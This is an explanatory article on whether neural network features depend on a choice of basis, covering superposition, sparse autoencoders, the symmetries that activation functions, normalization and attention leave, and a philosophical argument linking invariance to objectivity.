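# Privileged bases and rotational symmetry: do neural network features depend on a choice of basis?

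## What are activations, bases and features?

A neural network represents an input, such as a sentence or an image, as lists of numbers, which it transforms layer by layer into an output. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what a trained network computes, treat each list as a point in a space of many dimensions. They look for directions in that space that correspond to *features*, the properties of the input that the network represents. One direction might stand for "this text is in French". But the numbers that describe a point depend on the choice of axes, and there are infinitely many sets of axes to choose from. The computer happens to store the numbers for one of them. If no set of axes is better than the others, what makes one particular direction the feature for French?

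### The parts of a network

An *activation vector* is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one input. The number of entries, d, is the dimension of the activation space. In language models, d ranges from hundreds to tens of thousands.

A simple layer turns one activation vector into the next in two steps. It first multiplies the vector by a *weight matrix*, a table of learned numbers in which each row gives one output as a weighted sum of all the inputs. Usually it also adds a fixed list of numbers, the bias. It then applies an *activation function* to each resulting number separately. The simplest common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero; GELU is a similar but smooth function. A coordinate that passes through an activation function on its own in this way is called a *neuron*.

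Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token, the *residual stream*. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back into it, so the stream at any depth is the sum of everything that earlier layers wrote. Attention layers move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP layers (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on each token alone, and they contain the neurons. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, write the effect of an MLP layer on the stream h, leaving attention aside, essentially as

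$$h_{\text{new}} = h + W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,\gamma(h) + b_{\text{in}}\big) + b_{\text{out}}$$

Here σ is the activation function, and the neurons are the entries of the vector it outputs. There are typically four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The activation function is never applied directly to h, so the coordinates of the residual stream are not neurons in this sense. Normalization, γ, rescales the vector before it enters a layer so that its numbers keep a steady overall size.

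The weights come from training. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves all the weights a small step in the direction that most quickly lowers the error on a batch of examples. Adam, which is more commonly used for language models, smooths these steps over time and divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the recent size of that weight's gradients.

### Bases and rotations

A *basis* is a set of d independent directions, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. Every vector can be written in exactly one way as a sum of multiples of these directions, and the multipliers are its coordinates. The *standard basis* is the one whose coordinates the computer stores.

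Two dimensions are enough to see what changes with the basis and what doesn't. Take the vector x = (3, 4). In the standard basis it is 3 steps along (1, 0) plus 4 steps along (0, 1), and by Pythagoras its length is √(9 + 16) = 5. Now lay down two new axes, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). Each has length 1 and they are perpendicular, so the coordinate of x along each axis is just the dot product:

- along the first, 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5
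- along the second, −0.8 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 0

The same vector now has the coordinates (5, 0), and its length is still 5. Stacking the new axes as rows gives the matrix that does the conversion:

$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Qx = \begin{pmatrix} 5 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q^{\top}Q = I$$

The last equation defines an *orthogonal matrix*, one whose transpose is its inverse. Such matrices preserve all lengths and angles. A *rotation* here means any change of basis by an orthogonal matrix, including reflections. Other changes of basis don't preserve all lengths computed from coordinates. For example, with the slanted axes (1, 0) and (1, 1), the vector x has coordinates (−1, 4). Applying Pythagoras to these gives about 4.1, but the length of x is 5.

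A second vector, y = (4, −3), is perpendicular to the first and becomes (0, −5) in the rotated basis. Suppose a layer produces x when a text is in French and y when a text mentions a dog. In the standard basis, both coordinates respond to both properties, while in the rotated basis each coordinate responds to only one. Interpretability researchers call a neuron *polysemantic* if it responds to several unrelated things, and the example shows that this can result from the choice of axes alone. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with a 45-degree rotation, which mixes the neurons' responses but keeps the two feature directions perpendicular. Reversing the rotation recovers everything.

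### Features as directions

What is a feature, though? The usual working assumption, the *linear representation hypothesis*, concerns its form. Each feature i has a direction wᵢ in activation space, and the activation vector is approximately a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how strongly its feature is present:

$$h(x) \approx f_1(x)\,w_1 + f_2(x)\,w_2 + \dots$$

The strengths fᵢ can depend on the input in a very complicated way. Only the step from strengths to activation vector has to be linear. Early evidence for this linearity comes from word embeddings, the vectors that language systems assign to words. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen", as if there were a direction for gender.

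The hypothesis doesn't specify which properties count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and were not fully happy with any of them. The first counts every function of the input as a feature. This was too broad, because they wanted "cat" and "car" to be features but not mixtures such as "cat plus car" and "cat minus car". The second counts only properties that humans understand, which would exclude a chemical regularity that nobody has named but that a network predicting protein folding might use. They settled on the third, which counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that it was slightly circular.

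If the directions for cat and car are perpendicular and equally long, the directions for their sum and difference are too, since the two pairs differ only by a 45-degree turn. The geometry of these four directions therefore can't justify the intuition behind the cat-and-car remark, that the first pair is real and the second a mixture. The definition adopted in the 2022 paper instead bases this distinction on neurons, which are a particular set of axes.

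Sometimes a single neuron does look like the right unit. Gurnee and colleagues trained *probes*, simple classifiers that predict a property of the input from the activations, and limited them to a few neurons or just one. In the Pythia family of language models, they found single MLP neurons that are active on French text and nearly inactive elsewhere. In a model with 70 million parameters, setting one such neuron to zero raised the prediction error on French sequences by 8% on average and barely changed it on other text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the same change raised the error on French by only 0.2%, so a neuron can detect French well without contributing much to the model's predictions of French text. They also doubted that anyone could prove that such a neuron responds only to French, because it also fires on French names in English text and a proof would require a precise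 definition of French.

### More features than dimensions

A space of d dimensions has at most d mutually perpendicular directions. If a network represents more than d features, some of their directions must overlap, an arrangement called *superposition*. The overlaps can be small even when there are many more than d features, because the number of directions that can be almost perpendicular to each other grows exponentially with d.

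Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it in a small network that had to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them using a ReLU. When all the features were active most of the time, the network learned to represent the two most important ones on perpendicular axes and drop the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a regular pentagon. Sharing dimensions in this way causes *interference*. In a regular pentagon, a readout along one feature's direction also picks up about 0.31 of the value of each neighbouring feature, and a negative amount of the two further ones, which a ReLU can cut off. If features are *sparse*, meaning rarely active, they seldom interfere with each other, so the benefit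 of representing more features outweighs the interference.

Shi and colleagues describe an even smaller case, in which a single number, h = f₁ − f₂, stores two on-off features. A positive h means the first feature is on, and a negative h means the second is. This scheme fails only when both are on. If each feature is independently on for one input in a hundred, both are on for one in ten thousand. A purely linear readout does much worse, accounting for at most half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are.

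Superposition also makes neurons polysemantic, but here no change of basis can give each feature its own axis, as the rotation did in the French-and-dog example. A basis for a two-dimensional space has only two directions, which is too few for five features.

Researchers therefore look for a *dictionary*, a set of directions that may be larger than d, from which each activation vector needs only a few. The standard tool for finding one is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of the network under study. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, give the recipe. The SAE approximates each activation vector x as

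$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i, \qquad f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(u_i \cdot (x - b) + c_i\big)$$

where the dᵢ are the dictionary directions, of length 1, and the uᵢ, b and c are learned as well. Training minimizes the squared error of the approximation plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the strengths fᵢ, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues applied this to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors, and trained dictionaries with anything from 512 to 131,072 directions; they studied one with 4,096 most closely. The size of the dictionary is the experimenter's choice, and no one should read it as a count of the network's features. Whether models are really composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description", they left open, though the recurrence of similar features in different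 models inclined them towards the first view.

With an SAE, French appears as a direction that need not line up with any coordinate. In *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025) ran text in ten languages through Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. They looked for dictionary directions in the residual stream whose average strength was much higher for one language than for the others. They then deleted such a direction d by replacing x with x − d(d · x), which removes the component along d and leaves everything perpendicular to it unchanged. Deleting a French direction worsened prediction of French far more than prediction of Japanese. However, directions and languages did not quite match one to one. In some layers of the smaller Gemma model, deleting the top two French directions together worsened prediction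 of French by more than the sum of the effects of deleting each separately, and in six layers the second French direction was also one of the top two for Spanish.

### Kurtosis

Several arguments about special directions turn on a single statistic. *Kurtosis* measures how heavy the tails of a set of values are, in other words how much the rare extreme values dominate:

$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu)^4\big]}{\big(\mathbb{E}\big[(z-\mu)^2\big]\big)^2}$$

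Here μ is the mean and E is the average over the values z. The fourth power makes large deviations count heavily, and the division cancels the scale, so doubling every value leaves the kurtosis unchanged. A Gaussian distribution, the bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3 whatever its mean and width. Values that are +1 half the time and −1 half the time have a kurtosis of 1. A list of a hundred numbers in which one is 10 and the rest are 0 has a kurtosis of about 98.

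The kurtosis formula can be applied to two different sets of values. *Coordinate kurtosis* uses the d coordinates of one activation vector. *Source kurtosis* uses the dot products of one direction with the activation vectors from many inputs. Rotating the axes can greatly change coordinate kurtosis, but it does not affect source kurtosis as long as the direction itself stays fixed, because dot products do not depend on the axes.

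*Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) introduced coordinate kurtosis as a test for special axes. One can draw a random direction by drawing each coordinate from the same Gaussian and rescaling the result to length 1. If a network placed its features along random directions, the coordinates of an activation vector would be sums of such draws, so they should look Gaussian too, with a kurtosis near 3. Under a random rotation, the kurtosis of the hundred-number list above would drop from 98 to roughly 3. A kurtosis well above 3 suggests that the axes are special, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't show that they aren't, because features lying exactly along the axes could also produce it if their strengths were Gaussian.

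### Where the phrase "privileged basis" comes from

The term "privileged basis" entered interpretability through a series of articles from the AI company Anthropic. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) observed that every layer reads from the residual stream through one matrix and writes to it through another. Rotating the stream, and all those matrices to match, would therefore leave the model's behavior unchanged (normalization complicates this a little, and they mostly set it aside). They wrote that the stream "doesn't have a 'privileged basis'". They defined a basis as privileged when something in the architecture, such as a ReLU activation function, encourages features to line up with the basis directions. They considered the bases of a transformer's tokens, attention patterns and MLP activations privileged, but not those of the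 residual stream or of the query, key and value vectors inside attention layers. They thought it made little sense to look for "neurons" in the residual stream.

In the 2022 article on toy models, Elhage and colleagues imagine multiplying all word embeddings by a random invertible matrix M and building its inverse into the weights that follow. The outputs would stay the same but every coordinate would change, so studying the coordinates one by one is pointless. An activation function "breaks the symmetry" by making some basis directions special, and they use the word "neuron" only for those directions. A privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons, but superposition works against this, so the features may not align. They therefore consider a privileged basis only a minimal condition for asking whether a neuron means anything. The phrase has since gained other senses, and the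 same set of axes does not always qualify as privileged under all of them.

Usage also varies. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) call any stored coordinate of a hidden state a unit or "neuron", and ask whether these coordinates are arbitrary. They compared each of 12 language models from six families with the same small Pythia model. For every coordinate of one model, they used part of a set of 627 sentences to find the most correlated coordinate of the other, then measured the correlation on the remaining sentences. They then rotated one model's axes at random and repeated the procedure. If the stored axes were arbitrary, the rotation should make no difference. The average correlation fell only slightly, from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs. A rotation chosen by search to maximize the match did better than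 the stored axes, so they call the stored axes only "partially canonical".

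## Which changes of basis leave a network's behaviour unchanged?

When de Varda and colleagues rotated the axes of a trained model, they changed only the description of its activations. One can also adjust the network's weights so that it stores every activation vector in the new coordinates and still gives the same output for every input. Such an adjustment is a *symmetry* of the network. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, write the condition as f(g·θ, x) = f(θ, x), where θ stands for all the weights and g for the change to them. The strictest form of this condition must hold for every possible input x, not only for the data at hand.

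Applying one symmetry after another gives a symmetry, and so does reversing one. Mathematicians call a collection with these properties a *group*. Three groups matter here: GL(d), which contains all invertible d × d matrices; O(d), which contains the rotations and reflections; and the permutations, which reorder the d coordinates. How much of GL(d) leaves a network's behaviour unchanged depends on what happens to the activation vector between the matrix that writes it and the matrix that reads it.

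### A purely linear channel

Suppose nothing happens in between. One matrix writes the activation vector h = W₁x, and a second reads it to give the output W₂h. For any invertible matrix M, the product M⁻¹M is the identity, so inserting it changes nothing:

$$W_2W_1x = W_2(M^{-1}M)W_1x = (W_2M^{-1})(MW_1)x$$

The brackets on the right define a new network with the weights MW₁ and W₂M⁻¹. Its activation vector is Mh, and its output is the same as before for every x. (If the first layer adds a bias b, the new one has to add Mb.) For example, take

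$$W_1=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad W_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad M^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The new weights are

$$MW_1=\begin{pmatrix}3&2\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad W_2M^{-1}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

For the input x = (1, 1), the original network has the activation vector (3, 2). The new one has the activation vector (5, 2), whose first coordinate is the sum of the two original coordinates. Both networks output (7, 2).

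M lengthens this activation vector from about 3.6 to about 5.4, and it turns the perpendicular vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, so it is not a rotation. In a linear channel, the network's behavior determines only the product W₂W₁, not the lengths of activation vectors or the angles between them. Training to minimize the error doesn't determine a unique pair of matrices either because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, if one pair minimizes the error, so does every pair that M can produce from it.

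### What an activation function leaves

Now put a ReLU between the two matrices. Let Q be the rotation by 45 degrees, and take h = (1, −1). The result depends on whether the rotation comes before or after the ReLU:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(Qh)=\mathrm{ReLU}(1.41,\,0)=(1.41,\,0)$$

$$Q\,\mathrm{ReLU}(h)=Q\,(1,\,0)=(0.71,\,0.71)$$

So Q⁻¹ in the next layer no longer undoes the rotation, and no other matrix can either, unless the original network never used its first neuron. For h = (0, −1), the ReLU outputs (0, 0) in the original network and (0.71, 0) in the rotated one. To match the original network's output, the rotated network's next layer would have to give the first coordinate zero weight. But for h = (1, −1), only the first coordinate is nonzero after the rotated network's ReLU, so the next layer could not respond to that vector at all.

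Which changes can later weights make up for? Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, answer this with what they call the *intertwiner group* of an activation function σ. An invertible matrix A belongs to it if there is another invertible matrix B such that

$$\sigma(Az)=B\,\sigma(z)\quad\text{for every } z$$

One can then multiply the incoming weights by A and the next layer's weights by B⁻¹ without changing the output. If σ is the identity, every invertible matrix qualifies, as in the linear channel. For ReLU, the group consists of matrices PD, where D multiplies each coordinate by a positive number and P reorders the coordinates. Reordering works because ReLU treats all neurons alike. Positive rescaling works because ReLU(2z) = 2 ReLU(z), so one can double a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halve its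 outgoing weights. Flipping a sign fails because ReLU(1) = 1 but ReLU(−1) = 0. ReLU leaves d of the d² continuous degrees of freedom in GL(d), plus the choice of order.

Godfrey and colleagues also prove that the group determines the coordinate axes. If every matrix in the group maps a finite set of half-lines onto itself, those half-lines must all lie along the axes. One could therefore identify the neuron directions of a ReLU layer from its symmetries, without knowing how the computer stores the numbers.

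Other activation functions allow different changes of basis. The sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, allows only permutations. Tanh, which is also S-shaped but has values between −1 and 1, allows sign flips too, because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). The cubic function σ(z) = z³ allows any nonzero rescaling, but doubling a neuron's input multiplies its output by 8, which is why the definition lets A and B differ. GELU allows only permutations, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025).

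Many newer language models use gated MLP layers, in which each neuron's value is the product of two numbers, and only one of them, the gate, passes through an activation function. According to *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026), in one such design, SwiGLU, one can rescale the weights that produce the other number and compensate in the outgoing weights without changing the network's behaviour, but the gate's weights can't be rescaled this way. The paper treats this rescaling as the counterpart of ReLU's positive rescaling.

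Godfrey and colleagues tested their result on a small image classifier. They transformed the weights and biases that feed one of its ReLU layers, either by a random permutation with positive rescaling or by a random rotation. They froze the network up to that layer and retrained the rest for 50 epochs. Accuracy fell much less after the permutation and rescaling than after the rotation, as the theory predicts.

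It isn't nonlinearity as such that rules out rotations, but the application of the function to one coordinate at a time. Bird (2026), in *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, studies functions that change the length of the whole vector and keep its direction:

$$f(x)=\sigma(\lVert x\rVert)\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}$$

With σ = tanh, f shrinks the vector (1, −1) from length 1.41 to length 0.89. Rotating by 45 degrees before or after applying f gives the same result, (0.89, 0). A layer of this kind is nonlinear but has no neurons in the usual sense. Bird uses this rotational freedom to make one of the network's weight matrices diagonal, so that each coordinate feeds exactly one coordinate of the next layer.

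According to the survey by Zhao and colleagues, the known symmetries of tanh networks account, under certain conditions, for all the ways different weights can compute the same function. ReLU networks can have additional, hidden symmetries. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(ax + b) outputs zero for every x both when a = 0 and b = 0 and when a = 0 and b = −1, but no rescaling or permutation turns one setting into the other. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) lists the existence and number of symmetries as open questions.

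### Normalization and the residual stream

The residual stream of a transformer would be a linear channel too if layers read it directly, but they normalize it first. The simpler of the two common methods is RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)_i=g_i\,\frac{x_i}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)},\qquad \mathrm{RMS}(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^{d}x_j^2}$$

The gains gᵢ are learned numbers, one per coordinate. Suppose for now that they are all equal to 1. The root mean square depends only on the length of x, and a rotation preserves length, so normalizing and rotating can trade places:

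$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(Qx)=Q\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)$$

For instance, RMSNorm divides (3, 4) by its root mean square, 3.54, to give (0.85, 1.13). The rotation from the previous section that turns (3, 4) into (5, 0) also turns (0.85, 1.13) into (1.41, 0), which is RMSNorm's output for (5, 0).

Switching to the slanted axes (1, 0) and (1, 1) changes the behaviour of a network that uses RMSNorm. In these coordinates (3, 4) becomes (−1, 4), whose root mean square is 2.92 instead of 3.54, so RMSNorm returns a vector 1.21 times too large. The vector (1, 0) has the same coordinates in both systems, so RMSNorm makes no such error for it. Because the error varies from one vector to another, a single matrix in the next layer can't correct it. Apart from rotations, only a change of overall scale works with RMSNorm. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that multiplying a vector by a positive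 number multiplies its root mean square by the same number, so the two factors cancel when RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square.

Unequal gains do single out the coordinates. If g = (2, 1), the normalized vector (0.85, 1.13) becomes (1.70, 1.13), which the rotation turns into (1.92, −0.68). Rotating first and then applying the gains gives (2.83, 0). But the gains come immediately before a matrix, W_in, and multiplying each column of W_in by its gain has the same effect as multiplying the coordinates. We can therefore multiply the gains into W_in, set the original gains to 1, and then rotate.

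The older method, LayerNorm, first subtracts the mean x̄ of the coordinates from each of them:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x)_i=\alpha_i\,\frac{x_i-\bar x}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j(x_j-\bar x)^2}}+\beta_i$$

Here αᵢ are the gains and βᵢ are learned offsets. Subtracting the mean removes the part of x that lies along the *all-ones direction*, (1, 1, …, 1), which is defined by the standard basis. In the (3, 4) example, subtracting the mean gives (−0.5, 0.5), which rotates to (0.1, 0.7). Rotating first gives (5, 0), and subtracting the mean then gives (2.5, −2.5). *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) shows that, before gains and offsets, LayerNorm confines all vectors to a sphere within the plane perpendicular to the all-ones direction. Only rotations that do not tilt this plane still leave the network's behaviour unchanged.

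*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) removes this exception too. Let C = I − 11ᵀ/d be the matrix that subtracts the mean, where 1 is the all-ones vector. The method multiplies the token embeddings and every matrix that writes to the stream by C, so everything that enters the stream has mean zero. The outputs stay the same because LayerNorm would have subtracted the mean before each layer anyway. That subtraction now has no effect, and once the gains and offsets have been moved into the following matrices and biases, only RMSNorm is left. The rotated model therefore uses RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm, but it computes the same function as the original.

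For a network with RMSNorm and no separate gains, Ashkboos and colleagues prove what they call *computational invariance*. Write E for the embedding matrix and U for the final matrix, which turns the stream into predictions. For any rotation Q, the following weights give an equivalent network:

$$E'=QE,\quad W_{\text{in}}'=W_{\text{in}}Q^{\top},\quad W_{\text{out}}'=QW_{\text{out}},\quad b_{\text{out}}'=Qb_{\text{out}},\quad U'=UQ^{\top}$$

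The proof follows a vector through the network. The stream starts out as Qx instead of x, and RMSNorm preserves the rotation. The reading matrix undoes it, so the attention heads or neurons receive the same numbers as before and compute the same results. The writing matrix rotates these results, and adding them to the rotated stream gives a rotated version of the original sum. The same happens in every layer, and U undoes the rotation at the end. In their study of privileged bases, Elhage and colleagues rotated a trained model in this way, and its loss barely changed.

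The addition step requires all layers to share the same Q, because a sum of vectors in different coordinates is meaningless. Ashkboos and colleagues wanted a separate rotation for each block, so they had to insert an extra matrix into the stream between blocks to convert from one set of coordinates to the next. No existing weights can absorb this matrix. To compress models, they aligned the axes with the directions in which the activations of sample texts vary most, then deleted the coordinates that varied least. Meta's 66-billion-parameter OPT model kept 99% of its average score on a set of standard tasks after they cut 25% in this way. The rotation doesn't change the model's output, so the loss comes from the deletion. *QuaRot* (2024) uses the same invariance to run language models with 4-bit numbers, and *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) restates it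 for a newer compression method.

### Inside an attention head

An attention head multiplies each token's normalized stream by the matrix W_Q to get a query vector and by W_K to get a key vector. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key determines how much the first token attends to the second. The head also multiplies the stream by W_V to get a value vector for each token. It then averages the values, weighted by attention, multiplies the average by W_O, and adds the result to the stream.

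Queries matter only through their dot products with keys. Take the query (2, 1) and the key (1, 3), whose dot product is 5. If one doubles the first coordinate of every query and halves the first coordinate of every key, the vectors become (4, 1) and (0.5, 3), and the dot product is still 5. More generally, one can multiply W_Q by any invertible matrix A and W_K by the inverse of its transpose, and they cancel:

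$$(AW_Q)^{\top}(A^{-\top}W_K)=W_Q^{\top}A^{\top}A^{-\top}W_K=W_Q^{\top}W_K$$

The only operation between W_V and W_O is an average over tokens, which is linear, so this pair allows the same changes of basis. Only the products W_QᵀW_K and W_OW_V affect what the head does. The order of the heads doesn't matter either, because the layer adds up their outputs. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) report in *Functional Equivalence in Attention* that, for almost all weights, if two attention layers of this basic kind compute the same function, they have the same number of heads and these changes convert one into the other.

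In a layer with H heads of dimension d/H, this freedom amounts to two d/H × d/H matrices per head, or 2d²/H free numbers in total. The layer has 4d² weights, so the redundant fraction is 1/(2H), which is half with one head and about 4% with 12. Morrow (2026) derives this ratio in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* and suggests that it may be part of the reason many heads work better than one. The freedom is smaller still in *grouped-query attention*, where several query heads share one set of keys and values and so must also share the change of basis.

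Many current models restrict it much more through *rotary position encoding*, a way of telling the head how far apart two tokens are. It divides the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs, treats each pair as a plane, and turns the vector in each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each plane. A matrix Rₙ now stands between query and key, where n is the distance between the tokens:

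$$\text{score}=x_{\text{query}}^{\top}\,W_Q^{\top}\,R_{n}\,W_K\,x_{\text{key}}$$

The doubling and halving above fails this test. Suppose that at some distance the key makes a quarter turn relative to the query. The key (1, 3) becomes (−3, 1), and its dot product with (2, 1) is −5. The altered key (0.5, 3) becomes (−3, 0.5), and its dot product with the altered query (4, 1) is −11.5. Only changes that commute with the turning survive. Tran and colleagues prove that, for almost all weights, these consist of a rotation and a rescaling within each plane:

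$$\begin{pmatrix}a&-b\\b&a\end{pmatrix}\quad\text{for each pair of coordinates}$$

For a head of dimension 128, this cuts the number of free parameters in the query-key change of basis from 128² = 16,384 to 128. Rotary encoding singles out 64 planes, but no particular axes within them. It isn't applied to the values, so the value-output freedom is unchanged. The older sinusoidal encoding adds a position vector to the input before it reaches the head, so it preserves all the symmetries.

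*GaugeQuant* (2026) searches for the best basis for storing a model at low precision. It uses the value-output rotations but omits the query-key ones as too few to help. It can also rotate the MLP neuron outputs, but the weights can't fully absorb that rotation, for the reason shown in the ReLU example.

### How different can equivalent networks look?

Two networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights end up with different weights. If the networks differed only by a symmetry, one could undo the difference. Godfrey and colleagues tried this by connecting the early layers of one small image classifier to the late layers of another. When the connector could be any linear map, the combined network was almost as accurate as the originals. When the connector was limited to permutations and positive rescalings, the combined network lost less than 10 percentage points of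 accuracy at all but one of the layers. The neurons of the two networks corresponded to a large extent, but not one to one.

A related test is to mix the weights of two models in varying proportions and see whether the mixtures perform worse than the originals. Theus and colleagues first aligned the models, using one rotation for the residual stream, a permutation for the neurons of each MLP layer, and a generalized permutation for the attention heads. They then found mixtures with little or no rise in error for independently trained image transformers and GPT-2 language models, where permutations alone had often failed. Tran and colleagues had less success with fully retrained models on large datasets, including ImageNet and WikiText-103. They caution that a good alignment may still exist in such cases, because nobody can certify that a matching method has found the best one.

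Rotations also help in comparing models of different designs. In *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations*, Saha, He and Khosla (2026) rotated the activations of 21 image classifiers into a common space. They then took one model's vector for one of 5,000 new images and found the nearest of another model's vectors for those images. The nearest vector belonged to the same image 64% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.02% by chance. They chose rotations because these preserve the distances between activation vectors. But their comparison treats all rotated versions of a model as the same, so it can't show whether individual coordinates match.

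Distances and angles between activation vectors can change even when the network's function does not. For example, suppose three inputs to a ReLU layer with two neurons produce (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The third vector is at 45 degrees to each of the others. If we multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, but the third vector becomes (10, 1), which is less than 6 degrees from the first and more than 84 degrees from the second. In a network with one hidden layer, one can also split a neuron into several copies and divide its outgoing weights among the copies, or add neurons whose effects cancel out. In *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) used such changes to build networks that compute exactly the same function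 but whose patterns of similarity between inputs are almost uncorrelated.

Under certain conditions, choosing the equivalent network with the smallest weights removes this ambiguity. The size of each neuron's response then reflects its contribution to the function. Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favors such networks. But this preference comes from the training procedure, since all the equivalent networks compute the same function.

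### The remaining freedom, component by component

| Component | Changes of basis that preserve the output | What they leave fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Linear channel without normalization | Any invertible matrix, GL(d) | The product of the writing and reading matrices |
| MLP neurons with GELU | Permutations | Each neuron's values, apart from the order of the neurons |
| MLP neurons with ReLU | Permutations and positive rescalings | The neuron axes, and which neurons are active on which input |
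| Neurons with tanh | Permutations and sign flips | The neuron axes and the size of each response |
| Activation function that acts only on the vector's length | Rotations, O(d) | Lengths and angles |
| Residual stream with RMSNorm, gains moved into the next matrix | One rotation shared by all layers, and a change of overall scale | Angles and relative lengths |
| Residual stream with LayerNorm, gains moved likewise | The same, but only rotations that preserve the all-ones direction, up to sign; any rotation after conversion to RMSNorm | Angles and relative lengths after subtraction of the mean; before conversion, also the all-ones direction |
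| Queries and keys without rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix for each head | Dot products of queries with keys |
| Queries and keys with rotary encoding | A rotation and rescaling within each coordinate plane | The planes, and the dot products at every distance between tokens |
| Values and outputs of a head | Any invertible matrix for each head | The product W_OW_V |
| Set of heads in a layer | Permutations | The sum of the heads' outputs |

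## Does this freedom make feature directions a convention?

A rotated network gives the same outputs as the original but stores different numbers. It is tempting to conclude that the choice of which directions to call features is as free as the choice of axes. Set out in premises, the argument goes as follows:

1. If a symmetry turns one description of a network into another, the two descriptions state the same facts.
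2. Rotating the residual stream, along with all the weights that write to it and read from it, is a symmetry.
3. Such a rotation changes which coordinates carry a feature.
4. Therefore, there is no fact about which directions are the network's features. Choosing them is a convention.

This argument from symmetry is a reconstruction, but pieces of it appear in published work. For example, *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes all directions in the stream as in principle "equivalent with respect to rotation", and explains this by saying that the coordinates and the weights can be rotated together. These are two different claims, and the argument works only if they are the same. In their article on toy models, Elhage and colleagues observe that a random matrix could scramble every coordinate of a word embedding, but they do not conclude that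 feature directions are a convention. Right after this observation, they suggest finding a gender direction by taking the difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman".

### Invariance as the mark of a fact

The first premise has a long history in physics and philosophy. The New York Review of Books uses temperature scales to explain Robert Nozick's book *Invariances* (2001). Temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 degrees centigrade are 50, 68 and 104 degrees Fahrenheit. The third number is twice the second only in centigrade, but the gap between the second and third is twice the gap between the first and second on both scales. Nozick took this kind of invariance to be what makes a fact objective. The mathematician Hermann Weyl had already written in 1952 that "objectivity means invariance with respect to the group of automorphisms", the transformations that preserve a structure, in this case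 that of space-time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Symmetry and Symmetry Breaking* (2003) traces the idea from Weyl to Debs and Redhead's *Objectivity, invariance, and convention* (2007), which uses "invariantism" for the view that invariance is both necessary and sufficient for objectivity.

The standard example from physics is absolute velocity. Dasgupta (2016), in *Symmetry as an Epistemic Notion (Twice Over)*, compares a system of particles that obey Newton's laws with a copy in which every particle moves 5 miles per hour faster towards the north. Two particles travelling north at 10 and 30 miles per hour in the first system travel at 15 and 35 in the second. Their relative velocity is 20 miles per hour in both, and the masses, distances and accelerations also match. Newton's laws of motion and gravitation involve only the quantities that match, so both systems obey them.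 Galileo argued in 1632 that experiments in a ship's cabin come out the same whether the ship is at rest or sailing smoothly. Many philosophers infer that absolute velocity isn't real. Simon Saunders called it "the general lesson" that physically real quantities are invariant under exact symmetries.

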